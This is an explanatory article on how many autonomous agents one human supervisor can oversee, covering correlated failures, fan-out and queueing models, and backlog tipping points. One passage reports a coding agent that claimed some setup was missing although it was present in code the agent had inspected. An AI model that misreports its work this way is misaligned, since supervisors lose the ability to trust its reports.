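# When several of the AI agents under one human supervisor fail at the same time

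## One supervisor, many agents, and failures that come together

Delivery drones, driverless taxis and software agents do most of their work without human help, so one person can oversee many of them. This works only if few of them need that person at the same moment. Suppose one supervisor watches twenty delivery drones over a city, and radio interference disrupts satellite positioning in one district. Six drones stop and hover, and the supervisor must decide whether each should wait, fly home or land where it is. If each decision takes ninety seconds, the sixth drone hovers for seven and a half minutes, draining its battery, before the supervisor gets to it. During the nine minutes it takes to handle all six, the supervisor pays little attention to the fourteen drones still flying normally.

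Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which a person sets goals for a computer from time to time and receives information back, while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and acting. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. On an ordinary day, the drone supervisor spends most of the time monitoring. During the interference, the supervisor has to diagnose and intervene six times within a few minutes while continuing to monitor.

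### Monitoring, advice and takeover

Monitoring means watching an agent and making sense of its state without changing what it does. A supervisor can monitor many agents by moving from one display to the next, but can advise or take over from only one at a time. Advice leaves the final decision to the agent, while takeover gives it to the supervisor.

Automated driving has the clearest vocabulary for takeover. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, take two definitions from SAE J3016, the industry's standard set of terms. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle keeps steering and braking itself. In remote driving, the distant person does some or all of the driving in real time. Remote driving is a takeover,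 but a supervisor can also take over without operating the controls directly. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, points out that the remote pilot of a highly automated aircraft may be unable to work its flight controls and may only be able to redirect it with high-level commands. Takeover therefore means here that the supervisor directs one agent by hand, or decides for it, until it can continue alone.

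The same choice arises with software. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong path, even though an earlier search had already located the file. Later the agent reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it was in the source code the agent had inspected. After the failed read, a supervisor could take control, check the agent's later claims more closely, or let it carry on. Closer checking demands less of the supervisor than a takeover, but it still uses time that the other agents might need.

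An agent is nominal when it is working as designed without help. It is off-nominal in any state that calls for closer watching, advice or takeover, a deliberately broad category. A robotaxi that has pulled over safely to wait for guidance is off-nominal even if it hasn't crashed or broken down, because it will stay there until someone deals with it. Brettin and colleagues note that a vehicle can also stop in a way that leaves an unacceptable risk, for instance by braking in a straight line on an urban road with another car close behind.

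In partial degradation, some of a supervisor's agents are off-nominal while the rest work normally. The term describes the group, unlike the engineering term "fail-degraded", which refers to a single machine that keeps working below its normal performance. NASA researchers walked ten drone pilots through possible operations in four cases: everything nominal, a problem with one vehicle, a problem with several, and a compound case in which different vehicles had different problems. The pilots judged the cases realistic and likely to happen. The last two cases are partial degradation, and the compound case is probably harder for the supervisor, who cannot reuse one vehicle's diagnosis for the next.

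### How supervision is arranged

A remote drone pilot is commonly responsible for a known set of aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz cite the delivery company Zipline, which has worked with one operator for 24 aircraft. European operations more often have one operator for four aircraft, and some have one for ten, according to a Eurocontrol official whose remarks are recorded in Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), from a meeting of drone specialists at NASA. He added that the limit on flights depends on the expected workload, including contingencies, so regulators there already plan for more than routine operations.

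Waymo's remote assistants, by contrast, answer requests from the company's robotaxis and do not continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car's driving system can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, though no assistant was assigned a particular set of cars. After investigating the industry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported that the exact role of remote staff varies by manufacturer.

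En-route air traffic control covers aircraft cruising between airports. Each controller is responsible for the flights inside one block of airspace, called a sector, and hands each flight to the next controller as it crosses the boundary. Lacher notes that control centres often split or combine sectors, which lets them adjust a controller's workload. Most of these aircraft have pilots on board, so the controller issues instructions and never flies the aircraft. Controllers are useful to study because they have long managed many aircraft at once, but findings about them apply to unpiloted fleets only by analogy.

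People who run software agents mostly supervise the ones they started themselves. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this supervision as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and proposes escalation policies, which are rules for which decisions an agent must refer to a person. Agents currently refer decisions often. A study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, summarised in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. An agent that halts for approval is off-nominal while it waits, even though nothing has gone wrong, and someone running many such agents may have several waiting at once even on an ordinary day.

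These cases fall into two arrangements, which the evidence often doesn't separate. In fixed assignment, one supervisor keeps the same set of agents. In pooled supervision, several people share a fleet, and each request goes to whoever is free. Aviation researchers write the pooled arrangement as m:N, for m people and N aircraft, and use 1:N when one person supervises all the aircraft. Usage varies, and Lacher's definition of m:N also covers a single pilot with two or more aircraft. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) makes the distinction exact by treating requests for help as customers in a queue, which has one server under fixed assignment and m servers in a pool.

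A supervisor with a fixed set of agents can follow each one's history and may notice trouble before any request arrives, but can be swamped while a colleague has nothing to do. A pool of supervisors evens out the work, but the person who answers may never have seen the agent before and has to work out the situation from the start. Adding people does not automatically help. The Eurocontrol official described operations where going from one operator to two caused confusion because nobody had defined the roles well.

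Many operators plan to combine the two arrangements. Aptima reports that NASA's Langley Research Center intends to hand "unhealthy" aircraft from one operator to another so that one person can concentrate on the aircraft in trouble. Lacher also describes assigning one pilot to one aircraft as a possible fallback in an emergency. This works well for a single failure, but the opening example would require six free pilots.

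### Independent failures and common causes

How often six agents fail together depends heavily on why they fail. In a common-cause failure, one event disrupts the normal operation of several agents at once. Zio (2025), on dependent failures in engineered systems, lists outside events such as fires, floods and loss of power, and shared equipment, such as components that draw on the same electrical supply. In another kind of dependent failure, the failure of one system changes the odds that the next will fail, as when a stalled car blocks the car behind it.

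The drone specialists at the NASA meeting made their own list of what could affect a whole fleet, which in Aptima's record includes the control link, satellite positioning, software and hardware, hacking, weather and the operations centre. Failure of the operations centre may be the worst of these, since the supervisor loses their tools just as the agents begin to need them. Robotaxis have shown the same pattern on public streets. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that malfunctions caused by a power outage in San Francisco are among the reasons for public scrutiny.

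Software agents share causes of failure that are harder to see. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls it "false independence" when several reviewers run on the same model and so have the same blind spots. It also describes an "invalidation storm", in which frequent changes to an agreed specification force agents to redo their work repeatedly. When somebody edits a specification that twenty coding agents rely on, all twenty can need attention at once.

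A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let each of 20 agents be off-nominal 2 percent of the time. On average 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 agents then need help at any moment, which sounds comfortable for one person. If the agents fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them are off-nominal together is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of 20. For k = 6 there are 38,760 ways, and the formula gives 1.87 in a million. Seven agents add 0.08 in a million, and the larger numbers add almost nothing. The chance of six or more is therefore about 1.95 in a million.

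Now let a shared event be in progress 1 percent of the time, and let each agent be off-nominal with probability one half while it lasts. To keep the overall average at 2 percent, the agents must do a little better the rest of the time. Their off-nominal rate q outside the event has to satisfy

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × q = 0.02,

which gives q = 0.01515, or about 1.5 percent. During the event the agents behave like 20 coin tosses. Of the 1,048,576 possible outcomes, 21,700 have five heads or fewer, so six or more agents are off-nominal with probability 1 − 21,700/1,048,576 = 0.979. Outside the event the chance of six or more is about 0.4 in a million. Together,

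0.01 × 0.979 + 0.99 × 0.0000004 ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent of the time.

| | Independent failures | With the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents off-nominal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of time with no agent off-nominal | 67% | 73% |
| Share of time with six or more off-nominal | 0.0002% | 0.98% |
| The same, per year of continuous operation | about 1 minute | about 86 hours |

Six or more agents are off-nominal together some 5,000 times as often as they would be if they failed independently, although no single agent has become less reliable. The problem is easy to miss because each agent's own failure rate cannot reveal it, the correlation between any two agents is only about 0.12, and slightly fewer agents are off-nominal during the supervisor's ordinary hours. Even if the event were less severe and reached each agent with probability one fifth, six or more would still be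 off-nominal about 0.2 percent of the time, a thousand times the independent figure.

The numbers are invented, but the structure is an old one in reliability engineering. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows how to estimate a model of this type, due to Vesely, from failure records. In the model, random shocks hit a set of components, and each component has the same probability of failing at each shock. Components can also fail on their own between shocks. Equal probability is a simplification for real fleets, because a power cut hits the cars in one district much harder than those elsewhere.

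Pooling supervisors works very well against independent failures but may do nothing about shared ones. If five supervisors share 100 agents with the same 2 percent rate and failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more agents are off-nominal together, or six per supervisor, is less than one in a trillion trillion. If the shared event reaches the whole fleet, the chance is still about 1 percent. Pooling does help when the event is local. If it stops ten of one supervisor's twenty agents and none of the other supervisors' eighty, the five supervisors can take two each.

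Queueing models of supervision can miss simultaneous failures because many of them assume that requests arrive independently. Saephan and Sadler defend that assumption for routine radio calls, arguing that one pilot's aircraft are at different stages of their flights and so need calls at different times. That is a fair argument for routine calls, but failures with a common cause produce requests at the same time.

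The odds leave open what happens once the six agents are waiting, and the evidence has to answer three questions about that.

1. Where does workload jump? NASA's working group on these operations has suggested that the number of exceptions needing a human, more than the number of aircraft, drives a pilot's workload. If so, a supervisor may manage twenty nominal agents easily and struggle with three off-nominal ones. Workload might rise steadily with each further problem, or there might be a point at which one more makes performance collapse.

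2. How do supervisors, or the software that assists them, choose which agent to help? The drone with the least battery, the one over a crowd and the one that would take ten seconds to fix all have some claim to go first, and every choice leaves the others waiting longer.

3. Is mixed-mode operation stable? While the supervisor directs some agents by hand, the others run automatically in the same streets or airspace. The fleet recovers if the supervisor returns agents to normal faster than new ones drop out. It gets worse if stopped agents obstruct working ones, or if agents that nobody is watching slide into trouble of their own.

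## How many agents one person can handle: the capacity models

Engineers usually estimate a supervisor's capacity from two durations. Neglect time is how long the supervisor can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor must then spend to bring its performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* illustrates neglect time with a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. If the robot usually drives for 19 minutes before stopping and takes one minute to redirect, its neglect time is 19 minutes and its interaction time is one minute.

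Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. The same robot stops sooner when there are more rocks around it. A storm likewise shortens a delivery drone's neglect time, and it does so for every drone in the storm at once.

### From two durations to a number of agents

Olsen and Goodrich first work out what fraction of the supervisor's time one robot takes up, which they call robot attention demand:

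RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

NT is neglect time. IE is interaction effort, which they prefer to plain interaction time because most of the work is thinking, and an observer cannot easily tell when a person is thinking about a robot. For the robot above, RAD is 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. Fan-out, the estimated number of robots one person can operate effectively, is the inverse:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

Later papers mostly replace effort with interaction time, IT, and write the formula as

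FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

The second form gives 20 robots because, while one drives alone for 19 minutes, the supervisor can spend one minute on each of 19 others.

The offered load is the sum of all the agents' attention demands, meaning the supervisor time they need per unit of time. Fan-out is the number of identical agents at which the offered load reaches 1. A supervisor with 20 of these robots would therefore work without a pause and have no time for anything not included in the averages.

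A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. They also expect interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, since the supervisor has to remember the state and abilities of each one. To measure fan-out directly, they suggest adding robots until performance stops improving, or giving a person more robots than they can use and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, cite published figures ranging from two or three people for a single robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

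### Adding the time agents spend waiting

The simple formula describes a supervisor who never keeps an agent waiting. According to Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, this means requests must arrive one after another and be answered immediately, so that no queue forms. The supervisor must never be idle while a vehicle needs attention, and must always turn to the vehicle that needs it. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with humanoid soccer robots, also criticised the fan-out metric for assuming ideal conditions.

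Nehme and Cummings describe an extension, which Cummings and other colleagues proposed the same year, that divides waiting time by its cause:

WT = ΣWTI + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

WTI is waiting during the interaction itself, for instance while the supervisor plans a new route and the vehicle stands idle. WTQ is waiting in the queue because the supervisor is busy with another vehicle. WTSA is waiting caused by lost situation awareness, which means that the supervisor has not noticed that the vehicle needs help. The revised estimate is

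FO = NT / (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1.

The denominator omits WTI because interaction time already includes it. If the simple robot waits one minute in the queue and another minute unnoticed in each cycle, its fan-out drops from 20 to 19/3 + 1, or about 7.

The formula is deliberately conservative. It counts queueing as though it used up the supervisor's time, although the supervisor is helping another agent meanwhile. It is also circular, because the length of the queue depends on the number of agents, which the formula is meant to calculate. Still, it correctly counts the delay from simultaneous failures as queueing time. A supervisor facing six stopped drones also loses time to WTSA if one of them stopped without raising an alarm.

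Neither version of fan-out measures how well the fleet does its job, so Cummings and colleagues also proposed choosing the team size by cost. A team with too few drones misses targets, and one with too many includes aircraft that cost more than they contribute, so the cheapest size lies in between. This approach gives planners a range of workable sizes, which is more useful than a theoretical maximum.

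### Twelve agents, and then two in trouble

Twelve agents like the simple robot, each with a neglect time of 19 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, have an offered load of 12 × 1/20 = 0.6. The supervisor therefore appears to have 40% of the time free.

Suppose some agents degrade, so that each works for only 4 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of help. Each degraded agent then takes up 2/6 = 0.33 of the supervisor's time, nearly as much as seven normal ones.

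| Degraded agents | Load from normal agents | Load from degraded agents | Total offered load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The second degraded agent overloads the supervisor, even though the other ten agents are still normal. A planner who looked only at fan-out would have expected plenty of room, because twelve agents is below the limit of 20. Each degraded agent adds the same 0.28 to the load, but with the second one the supervisor can no longer catch up.

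An offered load of 1.17 does not make the queue grow forever, because an agent that is already waiting makes no further requests. The agents wait until the demand has fallen to what one person can serve. If all twelve wait equally long for each visit, that wait, w minutes, has to satisfy

10 × 1/(20 + w) + 2 × 2/(6 + w) = 1,

which gives w of about 1.5 minutes. That is the least they can wait on average, since irregular timing only lengthens a queue. The ten normal agents wait as well, although nothing is wrong with them, and the two degraded ones spend almost half their time either waiting or receiving help.

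Irregular timing already matters at a load of 0.6. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, following the exponential distribution standard in queueing theory, at least one of the twelve normal agents is waiting about 30 percent of the time. The average request waits 58 seconds. With that wait, the revised formula gives a fan-out of 10.7, slightly below the twelve agents assumed. With eleven agents, the average wait is 49 seconds and the formula gives 11.5. Eleven is therefore the largest team that doesn't exceed the fan-out calculated from its own wait, compared with the 20 agents given by the simple formula.

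These figures all describe long-run averages over agents that run into trouble independently. Suppose one event stops six agents at the same moment and each needs 2 minutes of help. The supervisor helps them one at a time, so they wait 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes, even if the supervisor ignores the other six agents. The same six requests spread evenly over an hour would cause no waiting. In both cases the supervisor does 12 minutes of work in the hour, an average load of 0.2, so a formula built on averages gives the same result. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan criticize the average-based estimate because it does not explicitly consider several robots needing help at once.

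In the terms of Saephan and Sadler's queueing model, the supervisor in the twelve-agent example is a single server. If three supervisors each have twelve normal agents, a request waits 58 seconds on average. If they share all 36 agents, they act as three servers and the average wait falls to 13 seconds. But if a common cause stops half the fleet, 18 agents need help at once, and with the supervisors helping three at a time, the last three still wait 10 minutes. If the event stops only six agents, all belonging to one supervisor, the three supervisors can help them in two rounds, and the longest wait is 2 minutes. These waits don't include the time a supervisor needs to understand an unfamiliar agent.

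### Simulating the person as well as the queue

A queueing model has to describe the operator who serves the queue. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that average neglect and interaction times are too coarse to predict much about a vehicle's behaviour. Their model instead uses recorded examples of four things: how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while the operator ignores it, how long the operator takes to turn to the next vehicle, and which vehicle the operator picks. It simulates a mission by repeatedly drawing examples that were recorded in similar situations and at a similar stage of the mission.

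In a test of the method, 64 people directed simulated vehicles through a building to collect objects. Each person ran the eight-minute mission with two, four, six and eight vehicles. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image. At the end of the mission the building blew up, and the operator lost a point for every vehicle still inside.

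Teams collected more objects as they grew from two vehicles to six, but going from six to eight brought no statistically significant gain. Olsen and Goodrich proposed such a plateau as a measure of fan-out. Losses were also higher with six or eight vehicles than with four. The averages show no sign of a collapse in performance, but the experiment stopped at eight vehicles, so it did not test a much heavier load.

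After 5,000 simulated missions for each team size, the model's estimates of objects collected were nearly identical to what people had achieved. It slightly overestimated the number of vehicles lost in teams of six and eight, but stayed within the margin of error. Crandall and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the operators' choices, which are harder to model in larger teams. More vehicles create many more combinations of states, so the recordings contain few examples of each, and getting every vehicle out in time requires precise decisions.

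The explosion works rather like a common cause. The vehicles otherwise behave independently, as the model assumes, but the deadline makes all those still inside urgent at the same moment. The estimates were least accurate for the outcome that depends on that moment. A model built from records of ordinary operation would have the same problem, but worse, with six simultaneous failures, because the records might not include any cases of an operator dealing with them.

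Nehme and Cummings also simulated one operator supervising vehicles of different types. They found that the effect of mixing types depended heavily on operator utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy. Under some strategies for dividing attention, a mixed team that kept the operator less busy could do better. A fleet of identical machines also becomes a mixed team when some of them degrade, because degraded agents have different neglect and interaction times. But this kind of mix makes the operator busier.

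The model includes operator habits, which a formula based on the machines alone leaves out. Some operators step in only when a vehicle needs them, while others constantly interfere with the automation, which cuts neglect time. An operator may also insist on planning a route by hand when an automatic planner is available, which lengthens interaction time. Two people with identical fleets can therefore face quite different loads.

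### Does fan-out promise too much or too little?

Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that neglect time depends partly on the supervisor. People sometimes intervened before the robot had detected a problem, for example when they saw it wandering into a dead end, and someone who distrusts a robot will step in much sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds a new model on this observation. It splits neglect time into the time a robot can actually operate by itself and the time its supervisor estimates that it can.

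The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can handle, called potential fan-out. The less accurate the supervisor's estimate of that ability, the further the number they can handle falls below the limit. A study tested this model against the two most widely used fan-out formulas. Both older formulas predicted more robots than people could handle, and the new model was more accurate.

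The twelve-agent example shows that underestimating or overestimating how long agents can run alone can hurt. Suppose the agents can run alone for 19 minutes, but the supervisor trusts them for only 9. Each agent then takes one minute of the supervisor's time in every ten, so the supervisor can handle 10 agents instead of 20. If the supervisor trusts them for 29 minutes, each agent is idle for ten minutes in every thirty, and on average only eight of the twelve are working or receiving attention.

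A common cause can open such a gap all at once. If a faulty software update cuts the time the agents can run alone from 19 minutes to 4, a supervisor who has not heard about it will keep checking them on the old schedule. Each agent then waits 15 minutes in every cycle before the supervisor notices. Cummings calls this wait WTSA, and adding supervisors who hold the same mistaken belief would not shorten it.

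*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirms that the new model is more accurate in a different test setting, where the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the way people interacted with them added complications. It also reports that the new model stays bounded after correction for measurement error, while the older ones do not. The ratio NT/IT grows without limit as interaction time approaches zero, so it can give absurdly large team sizes.

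*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports three experiments in which the new model predicted fan-out significantly better than the older ones. It also extends the model to commands given to a whole group of agents at once. Group commands allow a much larger team, but the supervisor sees and directs each member less well. After a common-cause failure, one instruction to land might deal with six drones that have the same fault, but it would be no use if each had a different fault.

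Work at Carnegie Mellon University seems to point the opposite way. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes that the maximum team size always equals or exceeds fan-out, so fan-out is a lower limit rather than an upper one whenever task lengths vary. Her earlier simulations with Dolan show how a team could exceed fan-out. Mau and Dolan put 25 robots under one supervisor, set the neglect time at 180 units, and counted how many robots the supervisor could finish helping within that time. They compared serving robots in order of arrival with a scheduling rule that generally favours short tasks.

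| Interaction times (units) | 180 divided by the mean | Finished in order of arrival | Finished when short tasks are favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All close to 15 | 12 | 10.88 | 11.55 |
| Mixed: 5, 25 and 45 | 7.2 | 6.60 | 11.06 |
| Mixed: 5, 45 and 85 | 4 | 3.65 | 8.40 |
| Mixed: 5, 85 and 165 | 2.1 | 1.78 | 6.51 |

When the supervisor helped robots in order of arrival, the total always fell slightly short of the average-based figure. When task lengths varied, a supervisor who favoured short tasks helped far more robots than that figure. But the simulation measures only the number of robots helped, and a supervisor can help many by picking the easy ones. In the second row, 25 robots with an average task of 25 units create 625 units of work in a period of 180. The supervisor who finishes eleven tasks leaves about fourteen unfinished, including the longest. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that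 long tasks may wait a very long time when the queue is long.

The two claims therefore differ in scope. Mau's is about the largest team a person could manage under a good schedule, and the second column of results shows that it cannot be about the average under any schedule. The scheduling work also assumes that each robot's estimate of its task time is accurate, that all tasks are independent and equally important, and that the supervisor follows the suggested order. Perkins and colleagues measured what people did, including the effects of their mistaken ideas about what the robots could manage. In practice, someone can fall well short of fan-out even if a supervisor with perfect information who followed the schedule could have exceeded it.

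When several agents fail at once, the pessimistic result is the safer guide. Failures with a common cause are not independent, as the assumption of independent tasks requires, and a new kind of fault is likely to make estimates of repair time unreliable. Good scheduling still helps, but less. If six agents each need 2 minutes, no ordering shortens the total wait, because there are no shorter tasks to do first.

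### Leaving the supervisor some room

If fan-out is the number of agents that takes up all of a supervisor's time, a fleet that has to survive failures should be much smaller. Whetten and colleagues looked for spare capacity in an experiment with 48 people who searched simulated buildings for explosives. Sixteen worked alone and the other 32 in pairs, most of them married couples. Some controlled six bomb-sniffing robots, and others controlled eight mine-sweepers as well. A simulated commander also sent questions every 12 or 13 seconds, and the number people answered was used to measure their spare attention.

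Each member of a pair kept more than 35 percent fewer robots active than someone working alone. In the harder condition, which used both kinds of robot, people in pairs answered 42 percent more of the commander's questions and reported 27 percent less time pressure. Each pair shared one fleet, and either person could command any robot, so these results are evidence about pooled supervision. Halving the number of robots under a single supervisor may not have the same effect.

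The second person added little to the search itself. Pairs found an average of 30.5 mines, against 28 for one person alone. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small difference to the task, since most mines lay near the entrances and the rest were harder to find. In the bombs-only condition, the six robots had only five buildings to search, which also left little for a second person to do. The pairs therefore had spare attention but almost no way to use it in this experiment.

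Whetten and colleagues concluded from a simulation that teams with some spare capacity can outperform teams working at or near their maximum. The simulated operator always turns to a robot exactly when its performance reaches the lower limit and leaves exactly when it reaches the upper one. They call this a severe limitation, since people rarely behave that way. It probably leads the simulation to understate the value of spare capacity, because a person who arrives late or stays too long needs some even when few robots need attention.

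With the loads from the twelve-agent example, a supervisor can have at most eight agents if the offered load is to stay below 1 when two are degraded. Six normal agents at 0.05 each and two degraded ones at 0.33 each add up to 0.97. When all eight work normally, the load is 0.4, so the fleet's operator would be paying for a supervisor who is free more than half the time. Fan-out would have allowed 20 agents, and the version with queueing would have allowed 11.

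Eight agents are still too many if an event hits half of them. When four fail at once, the last agent waits 6 minutes for help, and the offered load is 1.53 as long as all four stay degraded. If one visit restores each agent to normal, the supervisor can work through the four and return to a light workload. If the agents keep needing help every 4 minutes, or if the supervisor slows down under the strain, the spare capacity that was sufficient for two degraded agents will not be enough to catch up.

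## When a backlog clears and when it feeds itself: models of stability

A supervisor who falls behind during a burst of failures may not catch up once the burst is over. Suppose the radio interference over the drone supervisor's city lasts five minutes. When it ends, satellite positioning works again, but several drones are still hovering and waiting for a decision. A partly degraded fleet is stable if the backlog then returns to its ordinary level without anyone adding staff, removing agents or introducing new procedures. It is unstable if the backlog stays high or keeps growing after the original cause is gone.

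The same fleet can be stable after a small burst of failures and unstable after a large one. A stable fleet can still be unsafe, because a drone can run out of battery during a backlog that would have cleared ten minutes later.

### Two ways a backlog can sustain itself

If the supervisor's speed and the agents' request rate stay constant, any backlog eventually clears as long as the offered load is below 1. Two kinds of feedback can break this rule.

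People may work more slowly, or make more mistakes, when they are overloaded. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a mathematical model of people facing a stream of interruptions that they know how to handle but cannot ignore. In the model, an interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the backlog, so mistakes have the same effect as slowness. A supervisor who answers 2 requests a minute but gets 40 percent of them wrong resolves only 1.2 a minute.

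The other feedback comes from the agents. A drone hovering over a landing pad keeps the next drone from landing, so one unanswered request produces more. Waiting can also make the original request harder. After eight minutes of hovering, a drone may no longer have the battery to fly home, and the supervisor has to find somewhere else to land it. In *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015), the "snowball effect" is that delayed customers take longer to serve. The slowdown starts with one delayed customer and spreads to everyone behind, whereas a tired or overloaded operator is slower with every customer.

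### A burst of 8 and a burst of 15

A fluid model shows the effect of these feedbacks. It treats requests as water flowing into and out of a tank, and ignores random variation. Suppose one supervisor receives 1.5 requests a minute and can serve 2 a minute while the backlog is at most 10, but only 1.2 a minute when it is larger.

If a common cause adds 8 requests at once, the supervisor handles 2 a minute while 1.5 arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 0.5 a minute and clears in 16 minutes. If it adds 15, the supervisor handles only 1.2 a minute while 1.5 arrive, so the backlog grows by 0.3 a minute. Ten minutes later it has reached 18, even though the trigger is over and new requests are arriving at the usual rate.

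| Requests arriving per minute | Backlog of 10 or fewer | Backlog above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Clears | Clears |
| Between 1.2 and 2 | Clears | Grows |
| Above 2 | Grows | Grows |

The middle row is the dangerous case because the fleet runs well until something pushes the backlog past 10. This tipping point is one form of workload cliff. A burst of 10 clears in 20 minutes, but a burst of 11 never clears unless somebody intervenes.

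Blocking produces a tipping point even if the supervisor never slows down. Suppose the supervisor handles 2 requests a minute and each waiting agent causes one new request every 25 minutes. With B agents waiting, 1.5 + 0.04B requests arrive each minute, which exceeds 2 once B is above 12.5. A burst of 8 still clears, but takes about 26 minutes instead of the 16 it would take without blocking. A burst of 15 grows by 0.1 a minute at first, then faster as more agents stop and block others.

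The abrupt drop from 2 to 1.2 is a simplification, but Rudolph and Repenning found the same kind of threshold with a smooth curve. In their model, people resolve interruptions faster as the pressure from unresolved ones grows, but past a peak, more pressure slows them down. The simulated organisation recovered when they doubled the arrival rate of interruptions for one minute. After a one-minute increase of 120 percent, it briefly worked faster, then fell behind at about the seventh minute and collapsed.

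The closer the organisation already was to its maximum output, the smaller the shock that could tip it into collapse. Ordinary variation in interruptions could also cause a collapse. A simulation that had been safe collapsed after about an hour when the variation was doubled and the average number of interruptions stayed the same. Rudolph and Repenning ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. Even at the lowest level, some runs collapsed after 78 minutes, while others lasted 15,000 minutes. A long record of smooth operation is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is far from its tipping point.

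### Why recovery takes more than prevention

Once the backlog has reached 15, the supervisor needs load shedding, which means reducing demand by handing agents over, stopping them safely or admitting no new work. If the operator cuts arrivals to 0.6 a minute, the backlog falls by 0.6 a minute and reaches 10 after about 8 minutes. The supervisor then speeds up to 2 a minute and clears the rest in another 7, for a total of about 15 minutes. If the operator instead restores normal arrivals as soon as the backlog reaches 10, clearing it takes 28 minutes in all.

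A small cut in routine work achieves little. At 1.3 a minute the backlog still grows, and at 1.1 it takes 50 minutes to fall from 15 to 10. The supervisor could have sustained any rate below 2 before the burst, but afterwards the backlog shrinks only if the rate falls below 1.2. Letting five of the fifteen drones land without asking the supervisor would have prevented this without any cut in routine work.

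Handing over half the agents to a colleague also works, if one is free. Each person then has 7.5 requests waiting and 0.75 arriving per minute. Neither person is above the threshold, so both backlogs clear in 6 minutes.

An operator can also reduce the work each agent requires. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) describes a display for someone managing several drones while tracking a moving target. The display marks a region on the video, and the operator logs the target's position only if the target has left that region. Even then, the operator may skip the entry if other tasks matter more.

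### Why a real fleet jams

In the fluid example, a burst of 15 makes the backlog grow without limit, but in a real fleet, agents make no new requests while they wait. Suppose the 1.5 requests a minute come from 100 agents, each of which needs help about once every 67 minutes. With 20 agents waiting, the other 80 make 80 × 0.015 = 1.2 requests a minute, which is the rate the overloaded supervisor can serve, so the backlog stops growing.

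The backlog therefore settles at 20, rising to that level after a burst of 15 and falling to it after a burst of 30. In both cases, a fifth of the fleet's agents are out of action and each request waits nearly 17 minutes. This jam can last indefinitely, with no current fault to explain it.

The operator could break this jam by stopping half of the 80 working agents. The remaining 40 would produce 0.6 requests a minute, and the backlog would drop from 20 to 10 in about 17 minutes. But during that time 60 of the 100 agents would not be working, three times as many as in the jam, so the operator has a reason to delay.

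Smaller fleets are safer in this respect. If 50 agents produced the same 1.5 requests a minute, ten waiting agents would reduce arrivals to 1.2, and the backlog could not stay above the threshold. This protection exists only because waiting agents send no requests, and it disappears if they also block working ones.

### Giving the supervisor a rest

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, studied a supervisor whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. They describe the supervisor's state by a number x between 0 and 1, which changes according to

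dx/dt = (b − x)/τ,

where b is 1 while the supervisor is working and 0 while they are idle. The state drifts towards 1 during work and towards 0 during rest, and τ sets how quickly the past fades. A request that the supervisor starts in state x takes S(x) to serve. Savla and Frazzoli allow S to be U-shaped, so that both an under-stimulated and an overworked supervisor are slow.

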